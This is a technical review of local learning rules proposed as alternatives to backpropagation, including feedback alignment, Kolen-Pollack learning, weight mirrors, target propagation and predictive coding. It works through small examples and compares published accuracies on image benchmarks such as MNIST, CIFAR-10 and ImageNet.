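# Matching Backpropagation with Local Learning Rules: Equivalence Proofs and Image Benchmark Results

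## What it means for a local rule to match backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks, sends an error signal backward from the output through every layer to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would change the network's error. Local learning rules instead change each connection using only signals available at or near it. Neuroscientists are interested in these rules because brains seem unable to do what backpropagation does, and engineers are interested because some kinds of hardware might run them more efficiently. Papers that propose a local rule often claim that it "matches" backpropagation, but the word covers several different claims, some much stronger than others.

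### How a layered network computes and learns

A layered network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into an answer by a series of similar steps. Each layer takes the list that the layer below it produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, and passes each result through a fixed function φ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, layer k computes

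hₖ = φ(zₖ), where zₖ = Wₖ hₖ₋₁.

The entries of hₖ are the layer's activations, one for each unit (or "neuron"), and h₀ is the input. Most networks also add a constant to each unit, trained the same way as the weights.

A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired answer, called the target. Training lowers the average loss over many examples. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, so gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate.

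Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights with about as much computation as one more forward pass. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would also give the gradients, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for every example. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) explains that backpropagation needs less computation because it computes one error per unit and reuses it for every weight that feeds that unit. Let eₖ be the error at layer k, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each of that layer's activations. The algorithm then runs as follows.

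1. Run the network forward and keep every hₖ and zₖ.
2. Compute the error at the output. For a squared loss this is the output minus the target.
3. Give the weight from unit j to unit i of the layer above the gradient φ′(zᵢ) × eᵢ × hⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. A weight therefore gets a large gradient when its sending unit is active and its receiving unit bears much of the error.
4. Carry the error down one layer with eₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ(φ′(zₖ) ⊙ eₖ), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and go back to step 3.

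The superscript ᵀ marks the transpose, which is the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The layer's Jacobian contains the rate at which each output changes with each input. Its transpose, made up of Wₖᵀ and the slopes, carries errors from the layer's outputs back to its inputs.

The smallest network with an error to propagate between layers has two weights in a chain. In this example, the input x and the weights w₁ and w₂ all equal 1, there is no φ, and the target y is 0, with loss ½(output − y)². The forward pass gives h = w₁x = 1 and output = w₂h = 1, so the loss is ½ and the output error is 1 − 0 = 1. The gradient for w₂ is this error times h, which is 1. Multiplying the output error by w₂ gives the error at h, 1 × 1 = 1, and multiplying that by x gives the gradient for w₁, which is also 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights fall to 0.9, the output falls to 0.81 and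 the loss falls to about 0.33.

Anyone can run a proposed local rule on this chain by hand and compare its updates with the pair (1, 1). But because w₂ = 1, a rule that passes the output error down without multiplying it by w₂ would also get the right answer. With w₂ = 2, the output and the output error are both 2, so the gradient of w₁ is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, while that rule would give 2. With w₂ = −1, it would even get the sign wrong, giving −1 where backpropagation gives +1.

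### What backpropagation demands

Step 4 uses the forward weights. On an ordinary computer this is easy, since the program reads the same table by columns instead of rows. In a brain, or in a circuit whose connections carry signals only one way, a separate feedback path would need exactly the same strengths as the forward path, and would have to match them as they changed. This requirement is called weight transport. According to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016), the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named the problem.

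Backpropagation also delays weight updates, a problem called update locking. In the chain, w₁ cannot change until the signal has reached the output and the error has come back through w₂. In a 100-layer network, the bottom layer must wait for the 99 layers above it to compute forward and then backward. The network must store its activations in the meantime, because the gradient in step 3 multiplies the error by an activation computed earlier, in the forward pass. The memory this takes grows with depth.

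A rule can remove one of these demands and keep the others. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how networks compute and how they learn, tabulates which demands each family of rules relaxes. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, which removes weight transport but keeps update locking and stored activations. Synthetic gradients use a small helper network at each layer to predict the error before it arrives, which removes update locking but keeps weight transport. The term "biologically plausible" is therefore vague unless it is clear which demand the rule removes.

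Objections that backpropagation is biologically unrealistic are nearly as old as its popularity. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most neural nets of the day "unrealistic in important respects" and wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2021). One difficulty is that backpropagation, taken literally, would need information to travel rapidly backward along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Axons do transport material backward, but orders of magnitude more slowly than neural signalling (Lillicrap et al., 2016). Anatomists have also found little evidence of the precisely symmetric wiring that would let a second set of neurons carry the information back instead.

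Opinion has since softened. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues accept that the cortex could hardly deliver the error signals of the strict algorithm, but note that it has feedback connections throughout. They propose that feedback changes neural activity, and that differences between activities can approximate the error signals locally. Whittington and Bogacz's 2019 review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, treats how the brain might implement the algorithm as an open question. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026), Max, Jaras and colleagues built a model of several cortical areas that implements error backpropagation with separate populations of error neurons. Crick's argument therefore still counts against the literal algorithm, but much less against a circuit that arrives at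 nearly the same weight changes by other means, which is why equivalence proofs interest neuroscientists.

The hardware argument for local rules is that they could move less data. Graphics processors suit backpropagation because they multiply large dense matrices quickly and have enough memory bandwidth to make stored activations tolerable. Neuromorphic chips are a poor fit for it, since they keep memory beside the computing elements and communicate by sparse pulses. Local rules could reduce transfer between layers and let layers update in parallel, and *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) adds that they "may" save energy where communication is the bottleneck. That caution is justified, because the large energy savings that Al Mubasher and Awad report for Intel's Loihi chip come from sparse-coding problems. Engineers still train large pulse-based networks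 on graphics processors, using a variant of backpropagation, before moving them to neuromorphic chips. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey reports no deep network trained on a neuromorphic chip to the standard that backpropagation reaches.

### Grades of locality

Researchers define "local" differently. Montanari and colleagues call a rule local when the change in a weight depends only on that weight and the activity at its two ends. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, allows any signal available at the level of the synapse, the neuron or the layer. It presents this as a constraint on algorithms and does not claim strict biological realism. As a result, very different rules are all called local.

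The strictest rules are Hebbian. The basic version raises a weight in proportion to the product of the activities it connects. All activities in the two-weight chain equal 1, so this rule raises both weights and drives the output away from the target of 0, the opposite of what backpropagation does. Oja's rule, which adds a decay term to stop weights growing without limit, leaves both weights unchanged. Neither rule matches backpropagation here because no information about the target reaches the weights. Hebbian rules find structure in the input, and Oja's finds its main direction of variation, but they need a further signal to reduce a loss at the output.

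A broadcast signal is the simplest such addition. In its most basic form, the network sends one number, such as a reward, to every unit, and each weight's update combines that number with the activity of the two units the weight connects. This learns slowly in large networks because, as Lillicrap and colleagues explain, the estimate of each neuron's contribution to the error gets noisier as the number of neurons grows. A richer broadcast sends the whole output error to every layer through fixed connections, so each unit receives its own weighted sum of the output errors.

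Some rules instead take each layer's error from the adjacent layer. Each layer then needs feedback connections only from that neighbour, which looks local. But the error still has to pass down through all the layers in between, and the computation can be very close to backpropagation's.

Other rules give each layer its own small trained head, an extra classifier or projection that turns the layer's activations into a prediction. The layer trains on the loss of that prediction, its layerwise loss, and no gradient passes between layers. In the chain, one could attach a head with weight v to h, predict v × h, and train w₁ on ½(v × h − y)². With v = 1 the gradient of w₁ is 1, as before, but only because v, which replaces the rest of the network, happens to equal w₂. Training a head with more than one layer also requires ordinary backpropagation inside it, over a short distance. Blockwise training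 extends that distance by using backpropagation within groups of several layers and stopping gradients between the groups. If one group holds the entire network, this is plain backpropagation, so any claim about locality needs to include the number of layers per group.

Perturbation methods instead estimate gradients from random noise and a global score of whether the noise helped. They look more promising than they used to, because Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, made one competitive with backpropagation at pretraining transformer language models, although it required substantially more computation.

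### Four senses of "match"

Exact equivalence, the strongest claim, means that the local update equals the backpropagation update under stated conditions. If this holds at every step, and both runs start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, the two networks remain identical throughout training. Test accuracy then only checks whether the code implements the rule correctly. The conditions matter most, and they may, for example, restrict the network to linear units or fix the weights to special values.

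Limiting equivalence means that the local update approaches the backpropagation update as some quantity shrinks to zero. In the chain, for example, the gradient of w₁ can be estimated by raising w₁ by a small amount ε and dividing the increase in loss, ½(1 + ε)² − ½, by ε. The estimate is 1 + ε/2, which is 1.05 for ε = 0.1 and 1.005 for ε = 0.01, and it reaches the true gradient of 1 only in the limit. Equilibrium propagation, which lets a network settle once freely and once with a weak pull toward the target, has a theorem of this form, in which the vanishing quantity is the strength of the pull. Real training always uses a nonzero pull. If the pull is very small, the update depends on a tiny difference between two nearly equal states, which hardware noise can obscure.

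Approximate equivalence requires only that the local update point in a similar direction to backpropagation's. For feedback alignment, Lillicrap and colleagues give the condition eᵀWBe > 0 on average, where e is the output error, W the forward weights and B the random feedback weights. This means the feedback signal Be must lie within 90° of backpropagation's signal Wᵀe. In their linear network, the angle started near 90° and shrank during training without reaching zero, yet the loss fell as fast as it did under backpropagation.

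Accuracy parity means that the trained network reaches the same test accuracy as one trained with backpropagation, whether or not the updates agree. On recognising handwritten digits, the same paper reports a mean test error of 2.1% for feedback alignment and 2.4% for backpropagation, a difference of about 30 images in a test set of 10,000. One could conclude that this network does not need the exact gradient for this task, but not that feedback alignment is better or that it computes the gradient.

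The first of these claims implies the last if the runs are otherwise identical, but the last implies none of the others. Updates in a similar direction do not guarantee parity either, because small errors in direction can add up over many layers. Some rules are not designed to approximate the gradient of the output loss. In Forward-Forward, for example, each layer raises a score for real data and lowers it for false data, which Al Mubasher and Awad classify as following the gradient of a local objective. Accuracy is the natural comparison for such a rule unless there is a proof that the local and global objectives lead to the same updates.

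### Alignment, probes and baselines

Gradient alignment measures how close the local updates are in direction to the backpropagation updates. If u is the vector of all local updates and g is the vector of all backpropagation updates, the alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, u·g / (‖u‖‖g‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

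Suppose a fixed feedback weight b replaces w₂ in the chain's backward pass. The gradient of w₂ is still 1, but the update signal for w₁ becomes b, so the rule produces (b, 1) where backpropagation produces (1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.95 when b = 0.5. When b = −0.5 it is 0.32, which is still positive even though w₁ now moves the wrong way. The cosine for w₁ alone is −1. A cosine computed over a whole network can therefore hide a layer that is updating in the wrong direction, so per-layer figures are more informative. The cosine also ignores length, so an update in the right direction but half the proper size still has a cosine of 1.

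Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so in a large network an alignment of 0.1 is far above chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of 84°. How much alignment a network needs to learn well is a separate question. Papers also differ in which vectors they compare: Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between error signals arriving at the hidden layer, while others measure it between weight updates.

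A linear probe measures how useful a network's features are. The experimenter freezes the trained network and trains a linear classifier on its activations for labelled images. Researchers use probes mainly for self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled images and so produces no classifier. Probe accuracy depends on both the features and the probe's training. Even a network with random weights will score above chance, so a probe result needs to be compared with the scores of a random network and a network trained with backpropagation.

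Any comparison of accuracies also needs a matched baseline, a backpropagation run with the same architecture, data treatment, training budget and tuning effort as the local method. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports a test error of 18% for one convolutional network trained by ordinary backpropagation. Adding altered copies of the training images (data augmentation) reduces the error to 11%. Without the copies, a better search for training settings reduces it to 15%. These improvements of 7 and 3 percentage points involve no change of learning rule, and many published gaps between local rules and backpropagation are smaller. Al Mubasher and Awad also ask for parity "under comparable training compute". Authors probably fail to match the baseline more often than they realise.

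### The image datasets

Most published comparisons use a few image classification datasets, where the network assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

| Dataset | Training / test images | Resolution | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 10 |
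| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 100 |
| STL-10 | 5,000 / 8,000, plus 100,000 unlabelled | 96×96, colour | 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 / 10,000 (validation) | 64×64, colour | 200 |
| ImageNet (the 1,000-class version) | about 1.28 million / 50,000 (validation) | varies, usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 1,000 |

MNIST is the easiest of these image benchmarks. *The MNIST Database* recommends it for trying methods on real data with minimal preparation, and it still works for that. But so many methods score above 97% that it is hard to tell good learning rules from mediocre ones by their scores. Fashion-MNIST makes the task harder by replacing the digits with clothes in the same format.

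CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so it has only 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A rule can do respectably on CIFAR-10 and fall well behind on CIFAR-100. According to its Stanford page, the challenge in STL-10 is to learn from unlabelled images before using the few labelled ones, which come from a similar but not identical distribution. This suits self-supervised methods and linear probes. The STL-10 protocol trains on ten preset subsets of the labelled images, so a score from training on all 5,000 at once is not comparable with one that follows the protocol.

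Local rules have struggled most on ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, compared with 10% on MNIST. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class is correct. Feedback alignment matched backpropagation on digits but reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in experiments by Bartunov and colleagues, cited by Al Mubasher and Awad.

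## Random and learned feedback connections

Feedback alignment and the methods that grew out of it change only one part of backpropagation, the copies of the forward weights used on the backward path. An error signal still travels from the output to every layer, and each weight still changes according to the product of that error and the activity arriving at the weight. The simplest method replaces the copied weights with fixed random ones. Later methods train the feedback weights, and in 2019 two of these came within about one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

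### Fixed random feedback

Feedback alignment changes step 4 of backpropagation and nothing else. It replaces Wₖᵀ with a matrix Bₖ of random numbers that never change:

eₖ₋₁ = Bₖ(φ′(zₖ) ⊙ eₖ).

The weights into the output layer still get their exact gradient because the output error reaches them without a feedback path, while the layers below get an approximation.

When both weights of the two-weight chain start at 1, a feedback weight of 0.5 halves the update of w₁, and a feedback weight of −0.5 reverses its direction. About half of all random feedback weights have the wrong sign, so it isn't obvious why the method learns anything.

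The network learns because w₂ changes too, in a way that depends on w₁. Suppose the target is 2 and the feedback weight b is −0.5. The output of 1 is too low, so both weights should rise, but the negative feedback weight makes w₁ fall. With very small steps, w₁ changes in proportion to b times the error and w₂ in proportion to w₁ times the error. This keeps b·w₂ − ½w₁² constant at its starting value of −1, so w₂ = 2 − w₁² throughout. Once w₁ drops below zero, w₂ starts to fall as well, and training ends with w₁ ≈ −1.77 and w₂ ≈ −1.13, whose product is 2. By then w₂ has the same sign as b, so the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction. On the way, however, the output sinks to about −1.1, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to nearly 4.8 before it falls to zero. Backpropagation would have raised both weights to 1.41.

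The same argument works for matrices if the network is linear with one hidden layer, both weight matrices start at zero, and the steps are very small. Let e be the output error, η the learning rate, and B the feedback matrix. Each step adds −ηBexᵀ to W₁, so W₁ always equals BM, where M is the running total of −ηexᵀ. Each step also adds −ηehᵀ to W₂, and this term equals −ηexᵀMᵀBᵀ because h = BMx. So the forward weights W₂ equal ABᵀ, where A is the running total of −ηexᵀMᵀ.

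The sign comes out right as well. Each change in A is a change in M times Mᵀ, so A + Aᵀ = MMᵀ, for the same reason that the integral of m is ½m². If the hidden layer is much wider than the output, the columns of a random B are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so BᵀB is roughly a positive number c times the identity matrix. Then eᵀW₂Be ≈ ½c‖Mᵀe‖², which is never negative. This is the condition that Lillicrap and colleagues gave for useful feedback, and here ordinary training satisfies it. (Backpropagation could not even start from zero weights in this network, since each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor.)

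Lillicrap and colleagues checked the mechanism by splitting training into phases. They trained only the lower weights, then only the upper ones, then only the lower ones again, and by the third phase the random feedback had become useful to the hidden layer. Their results also suggest that W may move toward the pseudoinverse of B, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. On MNIST, the method still matched backpropagation's test error of 2.4% after they deleted half of the entries in the forward and feedback matrices.

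Timing also matters, though this is not visible in ordinary simulations because they alternate activity and error at each synapse. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, let activities and weights evolve together in continuous time. In their model, learning depends on how much the incoming activity and the error signal overlap in time. A moderate mismatch does little harm, but learning fails when there is no overlap.

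### Direct feedback and the scaling problem

Direct feedback alignment skips the layer-by-layer path. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sends the output error e straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own fixed random matrix:

eₖ = Bₖe.

Each Bₖ has one column per output unit, so ten columns for CIFAR-10. All layers can update at once when the forward pass ends, which removes the backward half of update locking. Some local self-supervised methods use direct feedback for the same reason. Nøkland reached zero training error even in convolutional and very deep networks, but claimed test accuracy "almost as good" as backpropagation's only for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR. The test result is what matters here, because a network can reach zero training error by memorising its examples.

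In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov and colleagues compared feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation (described below) with backpropagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many of the methods did well on MNIST but fell significantly behind backpropagation on the two harder datasets, especially in networks where each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. According to *Align, then memorise* (2020), feedback alignment "notoriously fails to train convolutional networks", which do well on most image benchmarks.

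### Copying the changes instead of the weights

If forward weights don't align with fixed feedback, the feedback weights can learn too. Kolen and Pollack pointed out in 1994 that two weights can become equal without either one's value ever travelling to the other. It is enough that both receive the same change A at every step and both decay by the same fraction λ:

W ← W + A − λW and B ← B + A − λB.

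Subtracting one update from the other cancels A and leaves W − B multiplied by (1 − λ), so after t steps the gap is (1 − λ)ᵗ times its original size. With λ = 0.01, about 0.7% of the gap remains after 500 steps, so the chain's gap of 1.5 between w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5 shrinks to about 0.01. The gap shrinks at this rate regardless of the size of A or what the network is learning.

As the gap closes, the local update approaches the one that backpropagation would make with the same weight decay. A drawback is that the decay also pulls the forward weights toward zero. With λ = 0.0001 this pull is weak, but the gap takes about 50,000 steps to shrink as much.

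Kolen and Pollack did not explain how a brain could make identical changes to two separate synapses, which looks about as hard as copying the weights. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, found a circuit that makes these identical changes. The change to a forward weight is the activity of its sending unit times the error of its receiving unit. The matching feedback weight runs in the opposite direction, so it receives that error as input, and a cross-connection can supply the activity. Each synapse then computes the same product separately. The circuit needs each forward unit to have a partner on the feedback path, and the two paths must share a learning rate and a decay rate.

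### Weight mirrors

The weight mirror, from the same paper, measures the forward weights by sending noise through them. Take the chain with w₂ = 2 and let h jump randomly between +1 and −1. The output jumps between +2 and −2, and the product of h and the output is 2 every time. A feedback weight that grows in proportion to this product moves toward w₂ without anyone reading w₂. In a whole layer, each output also contains contributions from all the other inputs, but independent noise makes those average to zero. If x has zero mean and variance σ² in every entry, and y = Wx, then

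E[xyᵀ] = E[xxᵀ]Wᵀ = σ²Wᵀ.

The rule ΔB = ηxyᵀ, with some decay to keep B from growing without limit, makes B converge to a positive multiple of Wᵀ. The error therefore keeps its direction but may change in length from layer to layer.

With a nonlinear φ, the result is approximate. The noise must be small enough that φ behaves almost linearly. The slopes must also be similar across units, unless the units can switch off their constant biases while mirroring. The network has to alternate between learning the task and mirroring, which Akrout and colleagues compare to being awake and asleep.

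They tested both methods on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks of 18 and 50 layers with shortcut connections. They also included sign-symmetry, in which the feedback weights share only the signs of the forward ones. Converted from their error rates, the top-1 accuracies were:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 69.9% | 77.1% |
| Kolen-Pollack | 70.8% | 76.1% |
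| Weight mirror | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Sign-symmetry | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Feedback alignment | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.7 points, so the Kolen-Pollack lead on ResNet-18 and its deficit on ResNet-50 are both small. Sign-symmetry did somewhat better (62.2% and 67.4%) when normalisation came before the nonlinearity instead of after it. The baseline looks fair, because all five methods used the same architectures, and Akrout and colleagues took nearly all the training settings from earlier work, searching for a better learning rate only for sign-symmetry. A small amount of weight transport remained, because they passed a normalisation scale, one number per feedback unit, from the forward path to the feedback path.

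The angles between the forward and feedback weights are consistent with these scores. In the Kolen-Pollack network, they fell to nearly zero within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The weight mirror kept them below 12° in every layer. With fixed random feedback, they stayed above 80° in most layers, so there was little of the alignment that lets small linear networks learn with such feedback.

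In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020), Kolen-Pollack learning again matched backpropagation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the settings Akrout and colleagues had specified. But it fell behind on the variant ResNet-50v2 and on deeper networks of 101 and 152 layers. The best settings depended heavily on the architecture. The proof establishes that the weights converge, but not how quickly they do so relative to other changes during training.

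### Sending targets instead of errors

Target propagation gives each layer target activations, and the layer adjusts its own weights to get closer to them. *Trust Your Targets* (2026) sets out the usual form, in which the output's target is the output moved a small step β down the gradient of the loss. A learned function gₖ, which approximately undoes layer k, then converts that layer's target into one for the layer below.

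Learned inverses are never perfect, and a bad one would give the lower layer a wrong target even when the output was already correct. Difference target propagation, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses only the change that the inverse predicts:

ĥₖ₋₁ = hₖ₋₁ + gₖ(ĥₖ) − gₖ(hₖ),

where ĥ marks a target. If layer k is already at its target, the last two terms cancel and the layer below stays where it is.

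Target propagation does not give the gradient, even with perfect inverses and tiny steps. Backpropagation multiplies the error at a layer's outputs by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, while target propagation in this limit multiplies it by the Jacobian's inverse. Suppose a layer doubles its first activation and halves its second, and the error at its outputs is (1, 1). Backpropagation passes down (2, ½), which changes the first activation most because a small change there has a large effect. Target propagation passes down (½, 2), the change that would remove the error. These vectors are 62° apart. The two methods agree in direction for every error only if the inverse and the transpose are proportional, as they are for a rotation.

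The Gauss-Newton method, an old alternative to gradient descent, treats the network as locally linear and solves for the change that would remove the error. In *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*, Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the targets in target propagation follow a Gauss-Newton step that treats each layer separately. *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021) lists these conditions: one training example at a time, a squared loss, invertible layers, and a step size that tends to zero. Invertible layers must all have the same width, which rules out nearly every image classifier, since a classifier has to narrow to 10 or 1,000 outputs. Meulemans and colleagues found that difference target propagation does not keep the Gauss-Newton property in networks that are not invertible, and they proposed a different loss for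 training the feedback to restore it.

Ernoult and colleagues went the other way in *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022). They kept the difference formula but trained the feedback so that its Jacobian, G, becomes the transpose of the forward Jacobian, J. Their method adds a little noise to a layer's activations, lets it pass up through the forward weights and back down through the feedback, and raises the agreement between what went in and what comes back. A second term penalises the feedback for reacting strongly to noise. For small noise the two terms average to −trace(GJ) + ½‖G‖², where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G, and the minimum is at G = Jᵀ. The weight mirror with decay minimises an expression of nearly the same form. Difference target propagation then tends to backpropagation as β shrinks, and Ernoult and colleagues reported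 its best results up to that time on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels. (Some forms of predictive coding get the Jacobian transpose exactly, by another local route.)

*Backpropagation-Free Deep Learning with Recursive Local Representation Alignment* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that sends errors through separate learned connections, which can skip many layers, and uses them to set a nearby target for each layer. The method does not try to recover the gradient. It also does not need the slopes of the units' activation functions, so it works even with units that output only a sign. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues report that residual networks trained this way generalise as well as those trained with backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but no theorem shows that the two methods' updates agree.

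### Learned feedback in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on Kolen-Pollack learning has concentrated on its sensitivity to variation in real synapses and analogue components. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) objects that the method only replaces the transport of weights with the transport of weight updates. If one synapse gets an extra change c at every step, the gap between the forward and feedback weights settles at c/λ instead of shrinking to zero. With a weight decay of λ = 0.01, that is a hundred times the mismatch from a single step.

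*Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025) presents Spike-based Alignment Learning (SAL), a rule that corrects mismatches between forward and feedback weights. It considers two neurons, i and j, that connect to each other and fire partly at random. If the connection from i to j is stronger than the one from j to i, j tends to fire sooner after i than i does after j. Each synapse can detect this imbalance from the timing of both neurons' spikes. The rule weakens a synapse when its sending neuron fires first and strengthens it when the receiving neuron fires first, with larger changes for spikes that are closer together. If both synapses follow the rule, their weights converge to their average. If only the feedback synapse does, its weight converges to the forward weight. The method needs noise because weak synapses would otherwise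 barely affect spike timing.

Gierlich and colleagues also tested a setup similar to the two-weight chain, in which a pair of model cortical neurons learns to imitate a fixed pair. Random feedback started with the wrong sign in about half the runs, and in those runs the forward weights moved away from their correct values. In their SAL example, the feedback weight switched sign after about five epochs, and the lower weight then recovered.

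A larger test used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. RDD is an earlier spike-based method from *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 83.8% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| SAL | 79.6% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Kolen-Pollack | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
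| RDD | 78.7% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| Feedback alignment | 69.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% |

SAL clearly beats fixed random feedback on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its 0.9-point lead over Kolen-Pollack on CIFAR-10 is about the size of the variation between runs. Backpropagation is still 4.2 points ahead of SAL on CIFAR-10, partly because the experiment aligned only the fully connected layers and left the convolutional ones with random feedback. A conventional network learned the forward weights, and a separate spiking network adjusted the feedback before each epoch, so the experiment did not show a spiking network learning from start to finish. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks*, a news item on the study, describes SAL as matching "existing approaches", which is true of the other alignment methods but not of backpropagation. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism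 for brain-inspired networks* (2026) is more precise and calls backpropagation the most accurate.

Learning can also improve direct feedback. In *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule that changes each direct feedback weight by the product of the hidden activity and the output error. In a linear network, the feedback to the last hidden layer converges to the transpose of the forward weights, which matches backpropagation, but the feedback to earlier layers converges to the wrong values. For example, in a chain of three weights whose last two are 3 and 2, backpropagation multiplies the output error by 3 × 2 = 6 to reach the first hidden unit, but the learned direct weight converges to 3/2. This weight has the right sign but the wrong size, and with matrices the direction can be wrong as well.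 The approximation should still be better than a random one, and Casnici and colleagues use it as a quick first step in predictive coding.

A group at MIT has asked whether a network could build its feedback path from scratch. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes how randomly connected units, following simple rules for changing their connections, can reorganise themselves into a network that learns. The theory in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) covers a rule of this kind, whose update is approximately the gradient update multiplied by a matrix, plus decay and a remainder. The proof does not establish that learning reduces the pathway misalignment. In the experiments, the misalignment usually fell, but it could rise when training became unstable.

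Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, tested how closely feedback weights must match forward weights in networks that obey Dale's law, the observation that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. These networks represent each signed quantity, including the error, as the difference between two non-negative signals. If both signals pass down through the same transposed weights, their difference obeys the backpropagation equation, so the update is exact as long as the forward and feedback weights match. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network of this type scored 56.4% with ordinary backpropagation and 56.5% with Abel and Ullman's local rule and matching weights. It also scored 56.4% when the feedback weights started as a slightly noisy copy of the forward weights, whether or not noise was also added to their updates. It scored 41.7%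 when the feedback weights started from independent random values.

Small errors in symmetry are therefore harmless in a network of this size, but starting from a noisy copy requires some mechanism to have copied the weights. The rule gives the forward and feedback weights equal updates, as Kolen and Pollack's does, but these runs used no weight decay (λ = 0). The gap between the two sets of weights therefore stays constant, which helps explain why the random start did so badly.

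Abel and Ullman's highest-profile result is on Tiny ImageNet, where their network reached 42.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network with the same number of channels trained by backpropagation. Their run used exact symmetry, so by their theorem the local rule computed the backpropagation update, and the 5.2-point gain is evidence for the paired units rather than the learning rule.

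## Predictive coding

When a predictive coding network gives a wrong answer, its hidden activities first move towards values that would have given a better one. The weights then change so that each layer's new activity is easier to predict from the layer below. Rao and Ballard proposed predictive coding in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex, and Whittington and Bogacz turned it into a supervised learning algorithm in 2017. Several proofs connect its weight updates to those of backpropagation, but each holds only under conditions that ordinary predictive coding does not meet.

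### Energy, settling and the weight update

In an ordinary network, the layer below fixes the activities hₖ. In predictive coding it only predicts them. The prediction is μₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁), and the prediction error εₖ = hₖ − μₖ measures how far the actual activities are from it. The energy is half the sum of all the squared errors:

F = ½‖ε₁‖² + ½‖ε₂‖² + … + ½‖ε_K‖²,

where K is the output layer. Training on one example usually runs as follows.

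1. Run the network forward. Every activity equals its prediction, so the energy is zero.
2. Clamp the output to the target. The output layer now has an error.
3. Hold the weights still and let the hidden activities settle, repeating the step hₖ ← hₖ + γ(−εₖ + Wₖ₊₁ᵀ(φ′(zₖ₊₁) ⊙ εₖ₊₁)), where γ is a step size.
4. Change each Wₖ by a learning rate times (φ′(zₖ) ⊙ εₖ)hₖ₋₁ᵀ.

The first term in step 3 pulls a layer's activities back towards their predicted values, and the second pulls them towards values that would better predict the layer above. Both steps lower the energy using only signals from neighbouring layers. But step 3 contains Wₖ₊₁ᵀ, so standard predictive coding still requires weight transport. The errors here are target minus prediction, so they have the opposite sign from backpropagation's eₖ.

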